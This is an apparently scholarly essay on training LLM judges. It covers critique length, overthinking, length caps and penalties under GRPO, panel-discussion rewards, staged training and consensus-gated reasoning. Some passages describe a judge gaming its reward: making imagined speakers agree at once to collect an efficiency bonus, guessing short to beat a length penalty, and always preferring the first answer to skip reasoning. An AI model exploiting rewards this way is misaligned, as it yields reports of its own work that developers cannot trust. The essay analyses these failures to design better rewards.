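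Tasks with more text after the peak did not always lose more accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, 78.8 percent of tokens came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, 61.4 percent of tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17.0 points. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, the ratio of harmful to helpful steps rose.

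*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of text that a model writes after first giving the correct answer. The text is verbose overthinking if the final answer is also correct, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong. In the paper's tests, mainly on questions about images, harmful overthinking occurred in 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and 24 percent of free-form ones. Methods that stop the model early cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

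Their definition of harmful overthinking would work badly for a pairwise judge. If a judge guesses at random at five successive points, about 47 percent of its critiques will be right at least once in the first four and wrong at the last. Those critiques would count as harmful overthinking even though the judge never knew the answer. Caldarella and colleagues argue that chance doesn't explain their own results, because the rate of harmful overthinking was higher on free-form questions, where a lucky guess is less likely. But a judge choosing between two answers has a high chance of a lucky guess.

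Both teams studied models that answer questions, so their percentages don't carry over to critiques. The reasoning in Guan and colleagues' tests averaged 8,281 tokens, many times the length of most critiques discussed so far.

### An invented example of a settled verdict

The settling point is a better reference for a judge than the first correct answer or the peak in accuracy. It is the earliest cut after which the most common verdict never changes. Finding it doesn't require a label, so a developer can use it on any pair.

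In an invented example, a judge writes a 600-token critique of a pair in which B is better. A researcher cuts the critique at seven points and samples 200 verdicts at each.

| Tokens kept | What the latest passage does | Verdicts for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing written yet | 45% |
| 100 | Lists criteria | 40% |
| 200 | Summarizes both answers | 35% |
| 250 | Finds an error in A | 80% |
| 350 | Describes the error again | 80% |
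| 450 | Solves the problem independently | 95% |
| 600 | Summarizes the comparison | 95% |

The most common verdict is A up to token 200 and B from token 250 onward, so it settles at token 250. The remaining 350 tokens make up 58 percent of the critique.

Not all of the extra text is redundant. The independent solution raises the share of correct verdicts from 80 to 95 percent. The second description of the error and the closing summary don't raise it, so they are more likely to be redundant. Together they take up 250 tokens, or 42 percent of the critique.

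A check can be worth making even when it changes nothing on a particular pair, because the judge can't identify beforehand which pairs need it. Suppose the text after the settling point averages 350 tokens, and that over 100 pairs a final check corrects five wrong verdicts, makes two correct ones wrong, and leaves the other 93 unchanged. It adds three points of accuracy overall, or about 0.9 points per hundred tokens, which is a higher rate than the long examples in *Think-RM* achieved.

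Later text can also improve the reasons for a verdict that has already settled. A judge might choose the kind reply for its bullet points and only afterwards notice its kindness. The verdict would be the same whether the critique was cut before or after that point, but only the longer version would pass Lai and colleagues' test. Better reasons matter more if a person or another model uses the critique to revise an answer than if the judge only supplies a reward.

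Conversely, text that changes the verdict isn't necessarily useful. The judges in *SLMJURY* that followed plausible steps to a wrong conclusion would show a late settling point, and all the text before it would appear to matter. Interpreting the settling point therefore also requires measuring accuracy at each cut, on pairs with known labels.

A developer could study critique-length inflation by applying the method to copies of a judge saved early and late in training, using the same pairs in both orders. Suppose the early copy writes 180 tokens and its verdict settles at 120, while the late copy writes 270. If the late copy's verdict settles at 125, nearly all the growth came after the judge had reached its verdict, and the developer would still need to check whether that text made the verdict more reliable. If it settles at 210, the judge is using most of the added text to reach its verdict,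 and comparing the two copies' accuracy at their settling points would show whether the added text makes the verdict more accurate.

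## Length caps, penalties and staged training

A developer may prefer to keep critiques from growing if most of the text that a judge adds during training comes after its verdict has settled. The simplest tool is a length cap, which gives zero reward to any critique longer than a fixed number of tokens. *MR. Judge* used one to train a judge that picks the best of two to four answers to a question about an image.

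### A cap on runaway critiques

The project trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone improved them but rarely led them to re-evaluate an answer, so the researchers added a fine-tuning stage with long reasoning examples. A text-only reasoning model wrote these examples from a description of the image, the candidate answers and a hint that gave the correct label.

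Fine-tuning made the critiques much longer, and reinforcement learning then improved the judge only marginally. The accuracy part of the validation reward kept rising, but the format part levelled off or fell. Most of the outputs that failed on format were repetitive or contained excessively long reasoning, and some never ended. The researchers think that the reward often favored longer responses, and that the base model had seen too little long text in pre-training to handle them well.

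The training examples may have contributed too. The reasoning model sometimes mentioned the hint, so another model edited those remarks out. The editing model's instructions suggest replacing a remark that the hint favors B with a line such as "Wait, there seems to be something wrong". The reasoning model had reconsidered because the hint gave it the correct label, but the edited example leaves out that reason. A judge trained on such examples may learn to express doubt without learning when doubt is useful. *MR. Judge* doesn't test this explanation.

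With a cap of L tokens, the reward becomes

R = 0.9 × (1 if the verdict is correct) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is correct), for critiques of up to L tokens

R = 0, for longer critiques

A cap of 1,024 tokens worked best, though the paper doesn't list the other values tested. Two training curves show both parts of the validation reward climbing steadily with the cap in place, but the benchmark results include no judge trained without it. The table compares the stages of training by percent accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images.

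| Training | 3B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.4 | 70.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 72.2 | 75.5 |

After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning added 2.8 points for the smaller judge and 5.2 for the larger. The paper also reports an average over three categories of questions, but the figure for the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge seems to contain an error. Its category scores of 55.2, 79.8 and 56.6 average 63.9, not the reported 68.9. With the corrected figure, reinforcement learning raised this judge's average by 7.2 points instead of 2.2.

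The cap removes the incentive to produce runaway outputs, but it can also reward a wrong critique more than a correct one. A correct critique of 1,100 tokens receives nothing, while a wrong one of 100 tokens receives 0.1 for its format. A judge that needs more than 1,024 tokens for a difficult image therefore gets more reward by guessing within the limit.

The cap has no effect on padding below the limit, since correct critiques of 200 and 1,000 tokens earn the same reward. The finished 7-billion-parameter judge averages 466 tokens on VL-RewardBench, up from 255 before training, so its typical critique is far below the limit.

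One published critique, about 300 words long, compares two descriptions of a children's soccer match, one of which mentions goalposts that aren't in the picture. The judge points out this error a little over halfway through, brings it up again under accuracy and under level of detail, and alludes to it in two concluding sentences that say nearly the same thing. The prompt lists the criteria, so some of this repetition follows from the instructions. But the critique is already under the 1,024-token cap, so the cap does nothing to discourage the repetition.

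A developer could use the tokens for voting instead. When the same judge wrote ten critiques per pair and took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.5 percent. The nine extra critiques, at 466 tokens each, add about 4,200 tokens, so the gain is about 0.1 percentage points per hundred tokens.

### A bonus for a target length

A reward can also favor a particular length. *GRPO Judge Experiments*, by the practitioner kalomaze, describes an informal attempt to train a judge on pairs of texts, one of which a language model had subtly corrupted. The judge writes notes and then names the better text. A correct verdict earns a reward, plus a bonus of 0.2 for correct formatting and another bonus that is highest when the notes are close to 128 tokens. A wrong verdict earns neither bonus, so a wrong critique can't outscore a correct one because of its length.

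kalomaze's post is weak evidence about controlling length, because it describes the length bonus as an afterthought and reports no run without it. The prompt also asks for exactly 128 tokens, so the judge might have written notes of about that length without the bonus. The post is more useful as an example of reward design, and one feature of the design affects the strength of the length bonus.

To encourage improvement, kalomaze scaled the reward for a correct verdict by the fourth power of the judge's accuracy on the current batch. Suppose the reward exactly equals that fourth power, and the length bonus is at most 0.2. At 50 percent accuracy, a correct, well-formatted critique gets 0.46 at the target length and 0.26 far from it. At 90 percent accuracy, the rewards are 1.06 and 0.86. In a group with one critique of each kind and two wrong ones, the correct critique at the target length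 gets an advantage of +1.45 early in training and the other correct one gets +0.42, compared with +1.20 and +0.78 later. The length bonus therefore has the most influence while the judge is still guessing and has had little chance to learn how much text it needs.

### A reward for skipping discussion

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls part of a critique's length without counting tokens. It trains a single 14-billion-parameter judge to write a panel discussion. Several imaginary speakers evaluate the answers separately, discuss them if they disagree, and leave the decision to a final judge if they still can't agree.

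The reward has four terms: outcome, discussion quality, efficiency and format. None of them depends on the number of tokens. The efficiency term comes closest to a length penalty, because it is highest when the speakers agree on the right verdict and skip the discussion.

| What the panel does | Efficiency reward |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict, unanimous from the start, no discussion | 1.0 |
| Correct verdict after the discussion corrected the panel | 0.8 |
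| Any other correct verdict | 0.3 |
| Wrong verdict after the discussion overturned a correct majority | −0.3 |
| Any other wrong verdict | 0.0 |

Unlike a cap, this reward distinguishes discussions that helped from those that did harm. When Qian and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 88.6 percent on RewardBench and from 87.5 to 85.2 percent on RM-Bench. The lower RewardBench score was slightly below the judge's 89.5 percent before reinforcement learning. The efficiency reward therefore seems to improve verdicts, but the comparison doesn't include discussion length, so it can't show whether the reward shortened the discussions.

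Because one model writes all the speakers, it can also earn the efficiency reward without being efficient, by making them agree from the start. This removes the discussion but may leave several evaluations with the same content. Qian and colleagues check for repetition by counting four-word sequences in the discussions that had already appeared in the first round, and find an overlap of about 15 percent. This rules out extensive word-for-word copying, but the count would miss a speaker who makes the same point in new words.

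One of their sample discussions shows that a bad argument can lead to a useful change of verdict. Two programs must find the fewest steps that reduce one integer to zero, where each step subtracts a second integer plus a power of two. Each power of two is at least 1, so after k steps the powers must add up to at least k. Program A lacks a check for this, which B includes. If the first integer is 5 and the second is 2, A returns 2, although the task is impossible and the right answer is −1.

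Two of the three speakers prefer B from the beginning, and both mention the missing check. But the argument that gains the most weight in the discussion is that A mishandles negative numbers, which is false because A tests for them explicitly. The third speaker switches to B because of this argument, and another becomes more confident. The discussion-quality reward would give this exchange the full 1.0, since a speaker changed position and the final verdict was right. Strong models wrote this discussion using the procedure that produced the training examples, so the trained judge may learn from exchanges like it.

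Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the panel format still uses more tokens than an ordinary critique. It took 1.5 minutes to produce 100 judgments, compared with 1.0 minute for a 32-billion-parameter judge with ordinary critiques. The reported accuracy figures also exclude any output without a readable verdict, so a discussion that never ended wouldn't lower the score.

### Four ways to charge for length

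A length penalty lowers the reward gradually as a critique gets longer. Length penalties for reasoning models can take several forms, which also apply to judges. In the formulas below, r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, L is the critique's length, B is the token budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A penalty on all critiques: R = r − λL/B

A penalty on correct critiques only: R = r(1 − λL/B)

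A penalty relative to the group, where Lmin and Lmax are the shortest and longest lengths in it: R = r(1 − λ(L − Lmin)/(Lmax − Lmin))

A penalty scaled by difficulty, where p is the share of correct verdicts in the group: R = r − λpL/B

The length penalty on all critiques can reward a short, wrong critique more than a long, correct one. With a budget of 1,200 tokens and λ = 1.2, the penalty is 0.1 per hundred tokens. A correct critique that uses the whole budget then receives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while a wrong one of 100 tokens receives −0.1.

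The table shows the GRPO advantages in a group with these two critiques, a correct one of 300 tokens and a wrong one of 600. The difficulty-scaled penalty also has λ = 1.2, while the two penalties that apply only to correct critiques have λ = 0.5.

| Critique | All critiques | Correct only | Relative to group | Scaled by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 tokens | +1.59 | +1.44 | +1.46 | +1.42 |
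| Correct, 1,200 tokens | −0.32 | +0.42 | +0.39 | +0.40 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.11 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.63 |
| Wrong, 600 tokens | −1.17 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −1.19 |

When the penalty applies to all critiques, training reduces the probability of the long correct critique more than that of the short wrong one. Setting λ below 1 prevents this, because the penalties for two critiques within the budget then always differ by less than the reward for a correct verdict.

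Penalizing length only in correct critiques also prevents it, as long as λ stays below 1. But this design doesn't discourage long wrong critiques, so a judge that tends to ramble when confused would still need a cap. With the relative penalty, nobody has to decide what a reasonable length is, but the penalty applies even when every critique in the group is already concise. The longest correct one still loses up to half its reward in this example.

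The difficulty-scaled penalty is largest on pairs that the judge usually gets right, where extra text is least likely to be needed. In the example, half the verdicts are correct, so the penalty is half as large as in the first design, and the long correct critique keeps a positive advantage. Pairwise judges need a different scaling because guessing keeps p at about 0.5 even when the judge can't tell which answer is better, whereas p is near zero and the penalty disappears when a model can't solve an open problem. The pairwise judge therefore still receives half the penalty on pairs where it may need to write more. Replacing p with max(0, 2p − 1) would set the penalty to zero when the judge performs at chance and to its full value when every verdict is correct.

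### Why a small penalty can act like a large one

GRPO complicates all four designs because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four critiques of a pair are all correct and have 200, 210, 220 and 230 tokens. Without a penalty, the judge would learn nothing from this group. With any of the four penalties, the rewards differ only by length, and GRPO rescales them to a standard deviation of 1. The advantages are therefore +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any λ large enough to make the formula's small stabilising constant negligible.

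Such groups become common as a judge improves. If it is right 90 percent of the time on every pair, about 48 percent of groups of seven are all correct. Those groups would train it only to write less, with advantages as large as those for getting the verdict right. Critiques could therefore shrink quickly even if the developer chose a small λ to be cautious.

Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a penalty of 0.1 per hundred tokens, the 200-token critique would get an advantage of +0.015 instead of +1.34. A developer who keeps the original GRPO could apply the penalty only to groups with mixed verdicts, but it would then no longer discourage long critiques on the easiest pairs.

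### What a penalty may cost in accuracy

If a penalty on all critiques subtracts 0.1 from the reward per hundred tokens, a check that takes a hundred tokens raises the expected reward only if it makes a correct verdict at least 10 percentage points more likely. Most useful checks would fall short of that. Hong and colleagues' long training examples improved accuracy on RewardBench by about 0.4 points per hundred added tokens, 1/25 of the required rate. With a budget of 1,200 tokens, λ would have to be below about 0.05 for that gain to outweigh the penalty. GRPO's rescaling changes the size of the resulting updates, so this calculation indicates what the reward favors but doesn't predict how far accuracy would fall.

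When the penalty applies only to correct critiques, the expected penalty for adding a check is lower on difficult pairs, because the judge is right less often. If the judge is right half the time, the expected penalty is roughly half the nominal one, as long as the total penalty is small.

Results in related settings don't show whether one design does more harm than another. The study of audio questions tested only one length penalty, and *JudgeLRM* combined its penalty for reaching the token limit with a bonus for longer reasoning.

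Even a clean result from a model that solves math problems wouldn't carry over directly to a judge, because lucky guesses reduce what a judge gains from reasoning. In the earlier example, the same reasoning ability raised accuracy by about 60 percentage points on an open question but only 30 on a pair. A penalty of 0.1 per hundred tokens would subtract 0.4 from the reward for 400 tokens of reasoning. The math model would still gain from reasoning, but the judge would get a higher reward by guessing, so the same penalty can train the judge to stop reasoning.

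A length penalty for a judge therefore needs its own test. The developer would train the judge on the same pairs with and without the penalty, then measure accuracy with the responses in each pair shown in both orders. Shorter critiques might make the judge sensitive to order again, and a benchmark that uses only one order would miss this. Outputs without a verdict should count as errors, because otherwise the results would not show the penalty's benefit in preventing critiques that run on without reaching one.

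### Reasoning examples before reinforcement learning

Staged training changes what a judge learns first, which can affect length without a length penalty. The most common form is a warm start before reinforcement learning. In *MR. Judge*, this beat reinforcement learning alone by 2.0 points for the smaller judge and 2.8 for the larger. With 1,250 pairs, each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so these gains are encouraging but not conclusive. Chen and colleagues' warm start improved accuracy over a cold start by a similarly small amount.

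Qian and colleagues looked more closely at which examples help. They fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model on four kinds of text and tested each version before reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| One model's critique | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Several independent evaluations | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Panel discussion | 89.5 | 83.8 |

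A critique before the verdict added only 0.3 points on RewardBench and 1.4 on RM-Bench. Several independent evaluations added little more, despite containing much more text. Discussions produced the large gain, scoring 5.2 points higher on RM-Bench than the independent evaluations. This suggests that a judge benefits more from examples in which speakers respond to objections than from examples that collect separate opinions. However, the comparison doesn't control for length, and a discussion is longer than the evaluations that precede it.

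Reinforcement learning then raised the panel judge's accuracy by another 1.8 points on RewardBench and 3.8 on RM-Bench.

### Changing the token limit during training

A developer can also raise or lower the token limit during training. A rising limit first trains the judge to be concise, then allows longer checks. If the judge keeps writing short critiques after the limit rises, it probably doesn't need the extra tokens. If the critiques grow, the developer still has to compare the run with one that had the high limit throughout to see whether the early restriction saved tokens or improved accuracy.

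Gradually lowering the length limit suits a judge that has learned to write long critiques from a stronger model. Imposing a short limit at once can leave the judge with almost nothing to learn from, because most groups may contain no correct critique within the limit. Lowering the limit in steps avoids this by letting the judge adapt to each limit before the next. Suppose each new limit is long enough for 80 percent of the judge's current critiques, and three quarters of those are correct. Then 60 percent of critiques succeed, and with seven critiques per group, only about one group in 600 has no success.

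The two clearest experiments with limits on judges don't test either schedule. Chen and colleagues trained each of their five judges under one fixed limit, and *MR. Judge* kept the same cap during training. A falling schedule would naturally extend Chen and colleagues' experiment. If a judge whose limit fell gradually to 512 tokens did better than one that started there, some of the loss at the short limit must have come from the difficulty of adapting to it rather than from the shortness of the critiques.

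Neither kind of schedule would affect a judge like Xu and colleagues', whose critiques average 270 tokens, unless the limit was very low.

### Easy pairs before hard ones

Another option is to sort the training pairs by difficulty and begin with the easy ones. The usual reason for doing this with a model that solves math problems is that hard problems provide no signal at first. A pairwise judge does get a signal from hard pairs, but much of it rewards lucky guesses. Starting with easier pairs, where the critique determines the verdict, would therefore reduce noise early in training.

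The effect on length is harder to predict. On easy pairs, a single check is often enough, and the judge might learn to stop after it. That habit would keep critiques short, but it could also prevent the judge from trying longer ones when it reaches the hard pairs, since GRPO can't reinforce critiques the judge never writes. Training three copies of a judge on the same pairs, one easy-first, one hard-first and one in random order, would show whether order affects length or accuracy.

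In *Scaling Generative Multimodal Reward Modeling via Multi-Stage Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained judges in stages ordered by type of data, not by difficulty. Their judge compares generated images as well as answers about images. They trained it first on 400,000 text-only pairs, then on pairs in which captions replaced the images, and finally on a limited number of pairs with real images. Accuracy rose from 66.6 to 75.9 percent on VL-RewardBench and from 70.2 to 75.7 percent on GenAI-Bench, which covers generated images.

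The aim was to make up for a shortage of labelled image pairs, and the results suggest that judging skills learned from text carry over to images. They can't show that the order of the stages matters, because the text stage also added a lot of training data. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the judge during the caption stage to help it transfer what it had learned. Testing the order alone would require mixing the same three kinds of data from the start and comparing the results.

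### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

A developer can let the judge skip the critique on pairs that don't need one, instead of using caps, penalties or staged training to change the critique's length. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes E-GRM, a method that uses the model's own answers to decide which pairs need a critique.

The model first gives five quick answers to the same question, sampled with different settings. The method then computes the share that agree on the most common answer:

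Consensus = (number of answers that match the most common one) / 5

If at least four of the five answers agree (a consensus of 0.8 or more), the model returns that answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one. Before reinforcement learning, Xue and colleagues fine-tune the model on direct answers for questions with high consensus and on step-by-step reasoning for the rest.

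On MATH, a collection of competition problems, 58 percent of the questions needed no reasoning. Xue and colleagues report that the method cut average response time by 62 percent and computation by 49 percent, compared with a version that always reasons, with no loss of accuracy. With the 14-billion-parameter model, always reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, which they attribute to errors that the extra steps introduced on simple problems. Reasoning similarly hurt the judges in *SLMJURY* that could already match an answer against a reference.

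The size of the savings is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. If the method cuts computing by 49 percent, removing it should raise computing by 96 percent, but the reported increase is 49 percent. Likewise, a 62 percent cut in response time implies a 163 percent increase without the method, but the reported increase is 55 percent. If the reported increases are correct, the method saves about a third of the computing and slightly more than a third of the response time.

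Xue and colleagues also tested E-GRM as a judge, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.5 on RewardBench and 79.2 on RM-Bench. But they measured how much reasoning E-GRM saved on math problems, and agreement means less when only two answers are possible. On an open-ended problem, four of five random guesses would almost never match. If a judge picks each of two verdicts at random with equal odds, at least four of five verdicts agree 37.5 percent of the time, so it would skip reasoning on more than a third of the pairs it can't judge.

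Consistent mistakes are worse. Suppose a judge's quick verdict on a pair is right only 30 percent of the time. At least four of five verdicts would then agree on the wrong answer in 53 percent of cases, and the judge would return that answer without reasoning. A judge that always prefers the first answer would reach full consensus on every pair and never reason.

A developer could catch that last failure by collecting the quick verdicts in both orders, three with each answer first. A judge that always prefers the first position would split its verdicts evenly and have to reason. Requiring all six verdicts to agree would also reduce agreement by chance to about 3 percent. The check would still miss pairs on which the judge is wrong in both orders because of the answers' content, and a developer can measure how common those are only with labelled pairs.
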